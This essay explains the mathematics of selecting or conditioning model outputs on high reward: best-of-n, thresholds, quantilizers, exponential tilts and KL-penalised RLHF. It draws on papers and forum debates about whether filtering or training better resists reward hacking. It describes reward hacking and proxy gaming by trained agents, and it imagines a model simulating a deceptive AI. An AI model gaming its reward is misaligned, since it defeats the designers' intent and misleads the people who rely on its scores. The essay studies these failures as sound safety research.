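# What Selecting or Conditioning on Very High Reward Does to a Model's Outputs

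## How outputs are selected or conditioned on reward

A generative model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, assigns a probability to every output it could produce, and running it draws one output at random according to those probabilities. Developers can make good outputs more likely by using a reward, which is a number that scores an output. They can draw many outputs and keep the highest-scoring one, discard those that score below a threshold, or train a new model to generate outputs conditioned on a high score. Each method changes the distribution of outputs. How the distribution changes when the score is very high is a question in probability theory, and the answer matters for reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing what the designers wanted.

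### The reference policy, the score and its error

The *reference policy* is the model before any selection, and $\pi(y)$ is the probability it assigns to output $y$ for a fixed prompt. An output is a *trajectory*, a sequence of steps, which are tokens (words or pieces of words) for a language model and actions for a program that plays a game or operates a computer. In the simplest mathematical setting, step $t$ earns a reward $r_t$ and the total is $R = r_1 + \dots + r_T$. Scoring models for chat replies usually produce one number for the finished text, but one can still split that number up by crediting each new token with the change it makes in the expected final score. These credits add up to the final score minus a constant. They need not be independent, though, and sums of dependent terms are much harder to analyse.

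Suppose a company uses a language model to draft replies to customers' complaints. The *true reward* is how well a reply settles the complaint. Nobody can check this for every draft, so the company trains a scoring model on past customers' ratings and uses its score as the *proxy reward*. The *error* is the proxy reward minus the true reward. A draft that deserves a 6 but scores an 8 has an error of 2, perhaps because past customers liked long apologies and this draft contains one.

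Researchers have the company's problem too, since human ratings are expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided it by using one large scoring model as a stand-in for the true reward and training smaller models on its labels. They studied *over-optimisation*, the stage at which more selection on the proxy reward lowers the true reward.

### Three procedures for getting a high score

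In *best-of-n* sampling, the company draws $n$ drafts independently from the reference policy and sends the one with the highest proxy reward. It sets $n$ in advance, so it knows how many drafts it will generate but not how high the best one will score.

Under *threshold conditioning*, the company sets a minimum reward and keeps drawing drafts until one reaches it. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) calls this procedure rewind-and-repeat. The accepted draft follows the reference policy restricted to drafts that reach the minimum. If a share $w$ of the reference policy's drafts do so, each of those drafts becomes $1/w$ times as likely, and all others have probability zero. The company needs $1/w$ draws on average.

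A *reward-conditioned policy* is a model trained on the company's archive of scored replies to predict each reply from the complaint and the score. The company then runs the model with a very high score as part of the input and doesn't discard any outputs. The Decision Transformer is a well-known design of this kind. A perfectly trained model would reproduce the replies that earned such scores in the archive. If the archive holds few or no such replies, the model has to extrapolate, and probability theory alone does not determine what it produces.

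### What best-of-n does to each output's probability

Assume for now that the reward is continuous, so that two draws never tie. Let $F(r)$ be the share of the reference policy's outputs that score at most $r$. For best-of-n to return an output $y$ with reward $r$, one of the $n$ draws must be $y$ and the other $n-1$ must all score below $r$. Any of the $n$ draws can be the lucky one, and each of the others falls below $r$ with probability $F(r)$. So the new density is

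$$\pi_n(y) = n\,F(r)^{\,n-1}\,\pi(y),$$

the form that Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, also use.

Since $F(r)$ is never more than 1, the multiplier is never more than $n$. This bound doesn't depend on the formula or on continuity. The company sends one of the $n$ drafts it drew, and the chance that a given kind of draft appears among $n$ draws is at most $n$ times its chance of appearing in one. If the reference policy writes an abusive reply once in a million drafts, best-of-100 sends one at most once in ten thousand replies, however highly the scoring model rates abuse.

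The formula also gives the selected output's average percentile. $F(r)$ is an output's percentile written as a fraction, so under the reference policy it is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The largest of $n$ independent uniform draws has mean $n/(n+1)$, so the best of 4 is on average at the 80th percentile and the best of 100 at about the 99th. The probability that the selected output has a higher reward than one new draw from the reference policy is also $n/(n+1)$, because the new draw ranks first among all $n+1$ draws with probability $1/(n+1)$.

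Best-of-n depends only on how the scoring model ranks the drafts. If the model squared all its (positive) scores, best-of-n would return exactly the same drafts. It is therefore rather insensitive to how extreme the highest scores are, unlike the exponential tilt defined below.

To measure how far the whole distribution has moved, the literature uses the *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler). It is the average, over outputs of the new distribution $q$, of the logarithm of how much likelier each output has become:

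$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\left[\log\frac{q(y)}{\pi(y)}\right].$$

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Threshold conditioning makes the calculation trivial, since every surviving output has become $1/w$ times likelier and the divergence is $\log(1/w)$. For best-of-n, write $U$ for the winner's percentile as a fraction. The quantity to average is $\log n + (n-1)\log U$, and $\log U$ has mean $-1/n$ when $U$ is the largest of $n$ uniform draws. The result is

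$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_n\,\|\,\pi) = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

This grows very slowly. Gao and colleagues pushed $n$ to 60,000 in one experiment and the formula puts that at about 10 nats.

The formula assumes that no two samples tie in reward, but a language model can write the same reply twice. Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula is in general only an upper bound on the divergence. Their simplest counterexample has two equally likely outputs, one with a higher reward than the other. As n grows, best-of-n soon returns the better output nearly every time. This at most doubles that output's probability, so the true divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. They assume that different outputs have different rewards, so the gap between the formula and the true divergence in their analysis comes entirely from repeated draws. Ties between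 different outputs have the same effect if the procedure breaks them at random.

The formula is accurate when $n^2$ times the probability of the most likely output is small. That is a safe assumption for a long reply to a complaint, but not for a prompt such as "What is the capital of France?", where Beirami and colleagues found the formula loose even at $n$ of about 20.

Best-of-100 and keeping the top 1% both need 100 draws on average, but best-of-100 moves the distribution by about 3.6 nats and keeping the top 1% moves it by about 4.6. The table gives the factor by which each procedure multiplies an output's probability, according to the output's rank under the reference policy.

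| Percentile under the reference policy | Best-of-100 | Keeping the top 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 50th | about $10^{-28}$ | 0 |
| 90th | 0.003 | 0 |
| 95th | 0.6 | 0 |
| 98th | 14 | 0 |
| 99.5th | 61 | 100 |
| 99.9th | 91 | 100 |

With probability $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, none of the drafts in best-of-100 belongs to the top 1%, and the company sends a lower-scoring one. This is why best-of-100 has a KL divergence about one nat lower than a threshold that keeps only the top 1%. At the same divergence, best-of-100 does slightly better than a threshold. A threshold with a divergence of 3.6 nats would keep the top 2.7%, and its output would beat a fresh draw 98.7% of the time, against 99.0% for best-of-100. For the same average number of draws, the threshold does better, so Beirami and colleagues don't recommend either procedure for every purpose.

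### Exponential tilts, and light and heavy tails

The *exponential tilt* is a smoother way of favouring high rewards. It multiplies each output's probability by the exponential of a constant $\lambda$ times its reward, and then rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1:

$$\pi_\lambda(y) = \frac{\pi(y)\,e^{\lambda r(y)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi(y)\,e^{\lambda r(y)}.$$

Tilts matter here because a tilt is the ideal solution to reinforcement learning with a KL divergence penalty, a standard way of training chatbots on human ratings.

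Suppose a model has only three possible replies: a curt one with reward 0, an adequate one with reward 1 and a thorough one with reward 2. The reference policy gives them probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With $\lambda = 1$, the multipliers before rescaling are $1$, $e \approx 2.72$ and $e^2 \approx 7.39$, so the weights become 0.60, 0.82 and 0.74. Dividing these by their sum, 2.15, gives the second row below.

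| | Curt (0) | Adequate (1) | Thorough (2) | Mean reward | KL, nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Tilt, $\lambda = 1$ | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 1.06 | 0.30 |
| Best-of-4 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 1.21 | 0.52 |
| Keep rewards of 1 or more | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.92 |

The tilt and best-of-4 agree on how often the thorough reply goes out and disagree about everything else. (The 0.52 nats for best-of-4 also fall short of the 0.64 that the formula gives, since four draws from three replies must contain a repeat.)

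If we add a fourth reply, an odd string of text with a reference probability of one in a million and a proxy reward of 20, best-of-4 returns it at most four times in a million. The tilt uses the same $\lambda$ as before, which looked mild on the three ordinary replies, but it multiplies the new reply's weight by $e^{20}$, or nearly 500 million. After rescaling, that reply has a probability above 99%. A tilt has no fixed cap like the factor of $n$ that limits best-of-n, and its effect depends on how fast the exponential grows compared with how fast high rewards become rare.

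The terms *light-tailed* and *heavy-tailed* describe how quickly extreme values become rare. In a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal, they become rare at least exponentially fast. In a heavy-tailed one, they become rare more slowly than any exponential. If the chance of exceeding $t$ is $e^{-t}$, going from 10 to 20 makes an exceedance about 22,000 times rarer. If the chance falls as $1/t^2$, the same step makes it only 4 times rarer. For a light-tailed reward, $Z$ is finite when $\lambda$ is small enough, so the tilt is well defined. Tilting a normal reward with variance $\sigma^2$, for example, raises its mean by $\lambda\sigma^2$ and leaves its variance unchanged. For a heavy-tailed reward, $Z$ is infinite for every positive $\lambda$, so no tilt exists. A real language model with a limit on output length has finitely many outputs, so $Z$ is always finite in practice, but the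 freak reply is an example of what an infinite $Z$ corresponds to in such a model.

The effect of selecting for high reward depends as much on the tail of the error as on the tail of the reward. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) treats a measure as the goal plus a random discrepancy, and finds that selection does very little harm when the discrepancy is normally distributed. When the discrepancy follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the top values of the measure.

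### Goodhart's law and three views of reward hacking

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish several mechanisms behind it, three of which are relevant to selection by reward. In the regressional form, selecting outputs for high proxy reward also selects for high error, so the winner's true reward predictably falls short of its score. In the extremal form, selection pushes outputs into a region where the old relationship between proxy and true reward no longer holds. In the causal form, an intervention to raise the proxy reward breaks its link with the true reward. Sorting finished drafts by score can produce regressional and extremal failures but not causal ones. A company that pasted an apology into every draft to raise its score would risk a causal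 failure.

People who accept all of these definitions still disagree about how much reward hacking to expect. One view is that selection is a fairly safe way to use a flawed reward, because best-of-n, as Gao and colleagues write, "searches very locally around the initial policy" and cannot make a rare behaviour more than $n$ times as common. Another is that the choice between selection and penalised training makes little difference. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) supports this view with a proof that, under certain assumptions, best-of-n and the optimal KL-constrained policy become equivalent in the limit of long outputs. A third view is that selecting for extreme scores mostly selects for error in the reward. It builds on the result in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that, when the error is heavy-tailed, some policies reach arbitrarily high proxy reward while achieving no more true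 reward than the reference policy.

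## The case that selection keeps outputs close to ordinary behaviour

Selection can only return outputs that the reference policy already produces. The argument is that if a company's drafts are mostly harmless, the ones it selects will be mostly harmless too, even when the scoring model is badly wrong. A theorem that limits how much harm selection can add supports this intuition, as does a looser argument that selection keeps useful correlations that training can break.

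### Quantilizers and their bound

The theorem comes from Jessica Taylor, who was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that she wanted an alternative to agents that maximise expected utility, such as a trading program that would crash the stock market if a crash made money. Her *quantilizer* ranks actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction $q$ of some base distribution, which might weight each action by how likely a human is to take it. The base distribution serves as the reference policy, so quantilizing is threshold conditioning with the threshold set at a percentile.

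The bound takes one line to prove. Let $c(y) \ge 0$ be the harm that output $y$ does. The company doesn't need to know this function. As with any threshold, no output becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely, and Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, checks that this also holds for an output that straddles the cut-off. Writing $\pi_q$ for the quantilizer,

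$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_q}[c] = \sum_y \pi_q(y)\,c(y) \;\le\; \sum_y \frac{\pi(y)}{q}\,c(y) = \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[c].$$

Suppose that one draft in 10,000 promises a refund the company doesn't owe, and that each such promise costs £5,000. Sending unfiltered drafts then costs an average of 50p per reply. Sending a random draft from the top 1% by score costs an average of at most £50 per reply, however the drafts are scored. The average reaches £50 only if all the refund drafts score in the top 1%, which is plausible because customers like refunds. If the scores are unrelated to refunds, the average stays at 50p.

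Taylor also proved that no other policy with the same protection has a higher expected proxy reward. Suppose the company wants expected harm to rise at most $t$-fold, for every possible harm function. All of the harm might lie in a single draft, so no draft's probability may rise more than $t$-fold. Under that cap, the policy with the highest expected reward multiplies the best draft's probability by $t$, then the next best draft's, and so on until the probabilities sum to 1. Those drafts make up a share $1/t$ of the reference policy, so the result is a quantilizer with $q = 1/t$. Best-of-n satisfies the same cap with $t = n$, but its expected reward is a little lower.

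A quantilizer mostly avoids the usual objection to agents that settle for "good enough", which is that building a ruthless maximiser is itself a good-enough plan. If people rarely build maximisers, the base distribution gives that plan little probability, and the quantilizer can multiply that probability by at most $1/q$.

### When the guarantee is worth having

Carey restates the bound in terms of true reward, which makes it easier to see how fast the bound weakens. Assume that the scoring model sometimes overrates a draft but never underrates one, so the error is never negative, and let $k$ be the average error under the reference policy. The quantilizer's average true reward is at least its average proxy reward minus $k/q$. The table computes this bound for invented scores with $k = 0.1$.

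| Drafts kept | Average proxy reward | Guaranteed average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| All | 5 | 4.9 |
| Top 10% | 8 | 7 |
| Top 1% | 9 | −1 |
| Top 0.1% | 9.5 | −90.5 |

The theorem gives a better guarantee for mild selection than for no selection, but a much worse one for strong selection. These guarantees describe the worst case, in which all the error is in the drafts that the company keeps. The theorem doesn't rule out that case for a company that keeps the top 0.1% of drafts.

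The assumption that the scoring model never underrates anything matters more than it seems to. Without it, an average error of zero could come from scoring half the drafts 100 points too high and the other half 100 points too low, and selection would then take the overrated half. Carey's proofs still hold if the model underrates drafts by up to a fixed limit. But if errors have no limit in either direction, only imitating the base distribution has any guarantee. If only overrating is limited, the best guarantee comes from either imitation or outright maximisation, never from anything in between.

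Carey also tried quantilizers on three games with deliberately flawed proxies. In a pinball game, the proxy was the score, but the true reward subtracted a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers, a known trick for scoring without really playing. In a driving game, the proxy was how far right the car was, but the true reward depended on finishing quickly. In a hopping robot game, the proxy was how far the robot leaned forward, but the intended goal was to keep moving without falling. For each game, Carey trained quantilizers to imitate the top-scoring fraction of human demonstrations and compared them with a reinforcement learner that maximised the proxy.

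The reinforcement learners gamed the proxy in all three games and earned less true reward than the quantilizers. A quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ clearly beat plain imitation of all the demonstrations in the hopping game, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. One of those was pinball, the only game in which the theorem's assumption held. I would not read this as evidence against the theorem, because each method had only five training runs and a learned imitation stood in for the exact quantilizer. But the results give little reason to expect large gains from quantilizing.

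### Correlations that filtering keeps and training can break

The bound treats the scoring model as an adversary. A second, more hopeful argument is that high scores usually do go with quality in ordinary text. It came up in the discussion under *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is "good"* (Buck, 2022), a blog post on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. Buck wrote that RLHF seemed no worse than other ways of getting useful work out of a model, such as filtering its outputs.

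The commenter davidad disagreed, arguing that human raters make systematic mistakes and approve of an impressive-looking fabrication more readily than of "I don't know". In a language model's training text, however, writing that looks well reasoned also tends to be coherent and consistent with other sources, and the model learns some of this correlation. Reinforcement learning then optimises the features that raters notice, which can break the correlation, whereas filtering finished text "preserves the correlations while optimising". The failure davidad attributes to RLHF is what Manheim and Garrabrant call causal Goodhart.

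Erik Jenner, another commenter, gave the simplest illustration, which uses two positively correlated, normally distributed quantities, $X$ and $Y$. If both have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.5, the highest $X$ among 1,000 pairs averages about 3.2, and the $Y$ paired with it averages about 1.6. If we instead change the distribution by moving the mean of $X$ to its old 99.9th percentile, about 3.1, and keep everything else the same, a single draw has a typical $X$ almost as high, but $Y$ still averages 0.

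If $X$ is how convincing a reply sounds and $Y$ is how accurate it is, selection improves both, while the parameter update improves only one. Jenner concluded that "parameter updates can destroy correlations in a way that conditioning doesn't". However, the example assumes an update that raises only one of the two means. An update that raised both would do no harm, and Jenner was unsure which kind RLHF makes in practice.

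Sam Marks, working with Eric Neyman and Drake Thomas, offered a longer example in which the damage follows from the training objective. A model has three submodules: A tries to be both true and persuasive, B only true, and C only persuasive. They produce independent normal draws $a$, $b$ and $c$, with means $\mu_A, \mu_B, \mu_C$ and standard deviations $\sigma_A, \sigma_B, \sigma_C$. The model combines them using weights $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ that lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1:

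$$\text{truth } T = \alpha a + \beta b, \qquad \text{persuasiveness } P = \alpha a + \gamma c.$$

Raters measure only $P$. Since $T$ and $P$ share the term $\alpha a$, they rise together, and selecting an output with persuasiveness $p$ gives an expected truth of

$$\mathbb{E}[T \mid P = p] = \alpha\mu_A + \beta\mu_B + \frac{p - \alpha\mu_A - \gamma\mu_C}{1 + (\gamma\sigma_C/\alpha\sigma_A)^2}.$$

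(Marks's comment omits the square on the ratio in the denominator, but dividing the covariance of $T$ and $P$ by the variance of $P$ gives the square.) In this example, training adjusts only the weights, not the submodules. Average persuasiveness is $\alpha\mu_A + \gamma\mu_C$, so training puts all the weight on whichever of A and C has the higher mean. Here are the results for equal starting weights, standard deviations of 1, and means of 2 for A, 2 for B and 3 for C.

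| | Average persuasiveness | Average truth |
|---|---|---|
| Before selection or training | 1.67 | 1.33 |
| Best of 1,000 | 3.19 | 2.10 |
| After training | 3.00 | 0 |

If A has mean 3 and C mean 2, training puts all the weight on A and truth averages 3.00, compared with 2.43 for the best of 1,000. So the example favours filtering only when being persuasive without being true is the easier way to get a high rating.

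Paul Christiano, one of the developers of RLHF, replied that the example's setup guarantees its result. Because the weights must sum to 1, the trained model cannot represent the distribution that selection produces, and must give up truth to gain persuasiveness. Selection avoids this trade-off by drawing many samples. Marks largely accepted that the result depended on such limits, and doubted that it explained the over-optimisation seen in practice, since over-optimisation also occurs with best-of-n and the example can't produce it in that case. The example still supports the narrower point that training can favour whatever causes high ratings, while filtering favours only what accompanies them.

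### Rare disasters in the reference policy

Everything so far assumes that the reference policy is safe. LawrenceC, a commenter under Buck's post, imagined a million ordinary sentences with rewards spread evenly from 0 to 100, plus one adversarial sentence with a reward of 100,000. Conditioning on a reward above 99 keeps about 10,000 sentences, so the adversarial one comes up about once in 10,000 draws. That is a hundred times more often than before but still rare, and LawrenceC offered this as a point in favour of filtering. If the threshold is raised to just above 100, however, only the adversarial sentence remains. The bound still holds, but it now permits a millionfold increase in a sentence's probability.

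For a language model, the disasters might be harder to recognise than one odd sentence. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a blog post about quantilizers built from such models, considers asking a model to write as a good and extremely capable biologist. The model might write as someone who only believes they are good, or as a deceptive AI posing as a biologist. Selecting more strongly for capability makes both more of a concern, because it favours less likely outputs, and little is known about how the model behaves there.

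A commenter on that post objected that the guarantee disappears if hidden costs have no upper limit. The proof requires only that the average cost under the reference policy be finite, but a company can't estimate that average from samples when rare events dominate it. If one reply in a billion causes a loss of £1 billion, the expected loss is £1 per reply, but a test of a million replies will almost certainly not include one that causes the loss. Keeping only the top 0.01% of replies by reward could raise the expected loss to £10,000 per reply.

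Repeated decisions weaken the protection further, and MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Suppose a disaster requires a particular odd action on each of five days, and the reference policy takes that action with probability 1 in 100 each day, independently. The full sequence then has a probability of 1 in 10 billion. A quantilizer that chooses each day's action from the top 10% could raise the daily probability to 1 in 10, which would make the full sequence 100,000 times more likely, at 1 in 100,000, even though $1/q$ is only 10. Choosing whole five-day plans from the top 10% would limit the increase to tenfold, so the protection depends on applying selection to whole plans.

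### How strong selection needs to be

Filtering may also owe some of its good reputation to how little of it people do. Jenner suspected that people "basically never filter strongly enough" to please raters as much as a fine-tuned model would. In the three-submodule example, if C's mean is 10 instead of 3, training reaches an average persuasiveness of 10, but a company would need more than $10^{36}$ drafts to expect even one that scored as high. Marks saw this as a reason why filtering might be uncompetitive. Comparisons between an everyday best-of-100 and a heavily trained model therefore involve very different amounts of selection.

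LawrenceC developed this point with a thought experiment. Reinforcement learning regularly finds sentences whose probability under the reference policy is below $e^{-30}$. A fair chance of finding such a sentence by sampling would require best-of-$e^{30}$, or about $10^{13}$ draws per reply, which nobody will ever run. LawrenceC concluded that "Best-of-exp(30) is not clearly safe either". A harmful reply with a probability of one in a trillion would almost certainly appear among ten trillion draws, and if the scoring model ranked it first, the company would send it.

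Jenner answered that training could still be worse than best-of-$e^{30}$ at the same strength of selection, because it might reach the high score in a different way, as in the two-Gaussian example, and LawrenceC agreed. They had in effect distinguished the claim that filtering is safer than training from the claim that filtering is safe, and the correlation argument supports only the first.

The remaining defence is that such strong selection is seldom necessary. Jenner thought it plausible that a user wants a good answer and not the single most compelling one out of trillions. davidad went further and expected that some of the answers humans approve of most are also among the most useful, so that even strong selection need not force a trade-off. Jenner wasn't convinced: if the answers that are easiest to follow tend to be false, and raters prefer answers they can follow, the top-rated ones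 may well be bad. (davidad was not very optimistic about filtering as a complete approach to alignment either, and defended it for near-term help with research.)

How much selection a task needs depends on how often the reference policy already succeeds at it. A commenter on *Quantilizers and Generative Models* described quantilizers as a tool for cases where the training distribution is safe and the task needs little filtering. Drafting a reply to a complaint is probably such a case, since one draft in ten or a hundred may be good enough. The post's example of a hard task is solving problems in quantum chemistry, which a random good person is about as unlikely to do as to take over the world. Finding a solution that rare requires a very large $1/q$, and the bound then allows the probability of a disaster to rise by the same factor.

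## The case that selection and penalised training produce the same shift

The argument about correlations compared filtering with training that maximises the reward without constraint. Developers who train on human ratings usually also penalise the model for moving away from the reference policy, and Buck Shlegeris cited this penalty in his reply to davidad. With the penalty, the ideal trained model is an exponential tilt of the reference policy, and Shlegeris saw no general reason why a tilt should cause more causal Goodhart than best-of-n.

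He later narrowed the claim. The two methods don't give identical outputs, but judging which does more harm at a given proxy reward requires an assumption about how proxy and true reward vary together. Without one, he wrote, "there's no particular reason to think of RL as worse". He wasn't fully satisfied with an argument that rests on the penalty, and the objections below mostly concern what the penalty can and can't do.

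### From a KL penalty to a tilt

If training only maximises average reward, the optimal model always writes the single highest-scoring output. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse and point out that even a perfect reward would not prevent it. The accompanying blog post, *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference*, describes a model that received a reward of 1 for any text containing "Paris" and 0 for any other text. Repeating the word earned nothing extra, but the model still ended up writing it as often as it could.

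With the penalty, training looks for the policy $q$ that maximises

$$J(q) = \mathbb{E}_{q}[r] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,\pi),$$

where $\beta$ is the price, in units of reward, of each nat of divergence. To find the best $q$, take the tilt with $\lambda = 1/\beta$ and solve its definition for the reward:

$$r(y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_\lambda(y)}{\pi(y)} + \beta\log Z.$$

Substituting this for $r$ in $J(q)$ makes the $\pi$ terms cancel and leaves

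$$J(q) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,\pi_\lambda).$$

The first term doesn't depend on $q$. The divergence in the second is never negative, and it is zero only when $q$ equals the tilt. So the tilt is the unique best policy. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for an agent's whole trajectories.

In the example with a curt, an adequate and a thorough reply, with $\beta = 1$, the reference policy has $J = 0.50$, best-of-4 has 0.69 and the tilt has 0.77. A policy that always sends the thorough reply gets the full reward of 2 but diverges from the reference by 2.30 nats, so its $J$ is −0.30. By the last equation, the gap of 0.08 between best-of-4 and the tilt equals the KL divergence between them.

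### Reward as evidence

Korbak and colleagues read the tilt as an application of Bayes' theorem. The reference policy is the prior, $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ is the likelihood, and the tilted policy is the posterior. In the three-reply example, the prior odds of a thorough reply against a curt one are 1 to 6. The thorough reply scores 2 points more, so at $\beta = 1$ the odds are multiplied by $e^2 \approx 7.4$ and become about 1.2 to 1. A larger $\beta$ makes the same score difference weaker evidence, so a strong penalty gives a modest update, as *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes. Threshold conditioning is also a Bayesian update, with a likelihood of 1 for outputs that reach the threshold and 0 for the rest.

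On this reading, choosing a target distribution is separate from choosing how to approximate it. Penalised training uses variational inference, adjusting the model's parameters to bring its distribution as close as possible to the target. Filtering is a sampling method that discards some of the model's drafts and leaves its parameters unchanged. If a company dislikes the results, it either chose a bad target or approximated a good one poorly.

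davidad accepted part of this. If training minimised the divergence while requiring every output to clear a threshold, the result would be exactly what filtering produces. But actual training mixes reward and penalty, which amounts to requiring a certain *average* reward, and davidad thought that the weight on the penalty simply traded helpfulness against causal Goodhart. LawrenceC replied that filtering involves the same trade-off, since a high enough threshold on a flawed proxy leads to the same trouble.

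The penalty at least weakens the example of two correlated normal quantities, in which $X$ is how convincing a reply sounds and $Y$ is how accurate it is. With a correlation of 0.5, raising the mean of $X$ by 3.1 and leaving $Y$ unchanged moves the distribution by 6.4 nats. Raising $X$ by 3.1 and $Y$ by 1.55 moves it by only 4.8 nats, because convincing replies that are also accurate are less unusual under the reference policy. Ideal penalised training on $X$ therefore raises $Y$ too, by the same amount as selection would. Jenner had come to see RLHF as worse than filtering, but was "much less sure" after considering the Bayesian result.

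LawrenceC added that penalised training has a worst-case guarantee of its own, as quantilizers do. A simple version follows from the derivation above. No policy can push $J$ above $\beta\log Z$, and this remains true if we put the error in place of the reward. That limits the average error of any policy $q$, and subtracting the limit from the average proxy reward gives

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\text{true reward}] \;\ge\; J(q) - \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[e^{\text{error}/\beta}\right].$$

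The last term is the same for every $q$, so training that maximises $J$ also maximises this guaranteed minimum. If the errors under the reference policy are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and $\beta = 1$, this minimum is $J(q) - 0.5$. If the errors are heavy-tailed, the last term is infinite and there is no guarantee.

### How close best-of-n comes to a tilt

Gui and colleagues group the methods into one class, in which each method multiplies an output's reference probability by a non-decreasing function of its reward. For penalised training the function is an exponential, and for best-of-n it is $nF^{n-1}$, where $F$ is the output's percentile as a fraction. Since $F^{n-1} = e^{(n-1)\log F}$, best-of-n is also an exponential tilt, with $\lambda = n-1$ and $\log F$ in place of the reward. $\log F$ is −0.69 at the median and −0.01 at the 99th percentile, and it cannot exceed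 0 however high the raw reward, so best-of-n can multiply an output's probability by at most $n$.

They then asked which policy, for a given KL divergence, most often beats a fresh draw from the reference policy. The win rate is the average percentile, so the derivation applies with $F$ as the reward. The optimal policy is therefore a tilt proportional to $e^{cF}$ for some constant $c$. Near the top of the ranking, $\log F$ is almost exactly $F - 1$, so best-of-n comes very close to this optimum. The largest gap is at $n = 2$, where best-of-n wins 66.7% of the time and the optimal policy wins 67.6%. At $n = 4$ the figures are 80.0% and 80.4%.

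So the two methods produce nearly the same shift if training uses percentiles as its reward, but with raw scores they can differ a good deal when $n$ is small. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) shows this with three outputs that have probabilities 0.75, 0.2 and 0.05 and rewards 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. Here is best-of-4 compared with the tilt that has the same divergence.

| | Low (0.016) | Middle (0.164) | High (0.820) | Mean reward | KL, nats |
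|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.750 | 0.200 | 0.050 | 0.086 | 0 |
| Best-of-4 | 0.316 | 0.498 | 0.185 | 0.239 | 0.42 |
| Tilt | 0.466 | 0.193 | 0.340 | 0.318 | 0.42 |

Best-of-4 uses only the ranking, so it makes the middle output much more likely even though that output is hardly better than the low one. The tilt leaves the middle output's probability about the same and raises the high one's. By $n = 50$ most of the difference has gone, with a mean reward of 0.770 for best-of-n and 0.778 for a tilt at the same divergence.

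*Soft best-of-n* closes the gap by making the final choice random. It draws $n$ outputs and returns one of them, choosing output $i$ with probability proportional to $e^{r_i/\beta}$. As $\beta$ approaches zero this becomes ordinary best-of-n, and a very large $\beta$ gives back the reference policy. For a fixed $\beta$, writing $\pi_{n,\beta}$ for the distribution it produces, *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proves that

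$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\lambda\,\|\,\pi_{n,\beta}) \le \log\!\left(1 + \frac{V}{n}\right),$$

where $V$ is the variance of $e^{r/\beta}$ under the reference policy, divided by the square of its mean. The divergence therefore shrinks at least as fast as $1/n$, and the paper also proves that no faster rate holds in general. Jiao, Chen and Li (2025), in *Connections between reinforcement learning with feedback, test-time scaling, and diffusion guidance*, draw the practical conclusion for bounded rewards: with enough samples, soft best-of-n gives the ideal result of penalised training with the same $\beta$, without any training.

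The number of samples needed depends on $V$. For the three replies to a complaint with $\beta = 1$, $V$ is 0.78, and 100 drafts bring the bound down to 0.008 nats. Adding the freak reply from earlier, with a probability of one in a million and a reward of 20, raises $V$ to about 990,000. The company would then need several million drafts for a good approximation, which would mean sending the freak reply nearly every time.

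The methods also differ across prompts, as Buck acknowledged. Best-of-100 moves the distribution by about 3.6 nats on every prompt where repeated drafts are rare. A tilt with one $\beta$ for all prompts moves it further on prompts where scores vary more. If scores are normally distributed, the tilt's divergence is $\sigma^2/2\beta^2$, so doubling the standard deviation $\sigma$ quadruples it.

### When the network cannot represent the target

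Korbak and colleagues concede that a language model may not be able to represent these tilted target distributions, and the blog post says that it generally can't. Marks also didn't expect fine-tuning to closely match a reference policy multiplied by an exponential factor, which seemed to him "a kinda crazy distribution".

His example of the three submodules illustrates this problem. Tilting that model by persuasiveness leaves the weights unchanged and raises the means of submodules A and C. With the numbers used earlier, raising each mean by 2.29 gives an average persuasiveness of 3.19 and an average truth of 2.10, the same as the best of 1,000. Training that changes only the weights can't reach this solution. Christiano added that, with a KL penalty, only such a limit on the model can produce this kind of mismatch.

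How a network falls short of the target depends on the training method. Penalised training minimises $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,\pi_\lambda)$, which penalises a model severely for producing outputs that are very unlikely under the target, but only mildly for leaving out some of the target's likely outputs. Imitating samples drawn from the target minimises the divergence in the other direction, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\lambda\,\|\,q)$, which has the opposite bias. A model trained by penalised reinforcement learning may therefore be narrower than one trained on selected samples, even if both had the same target.

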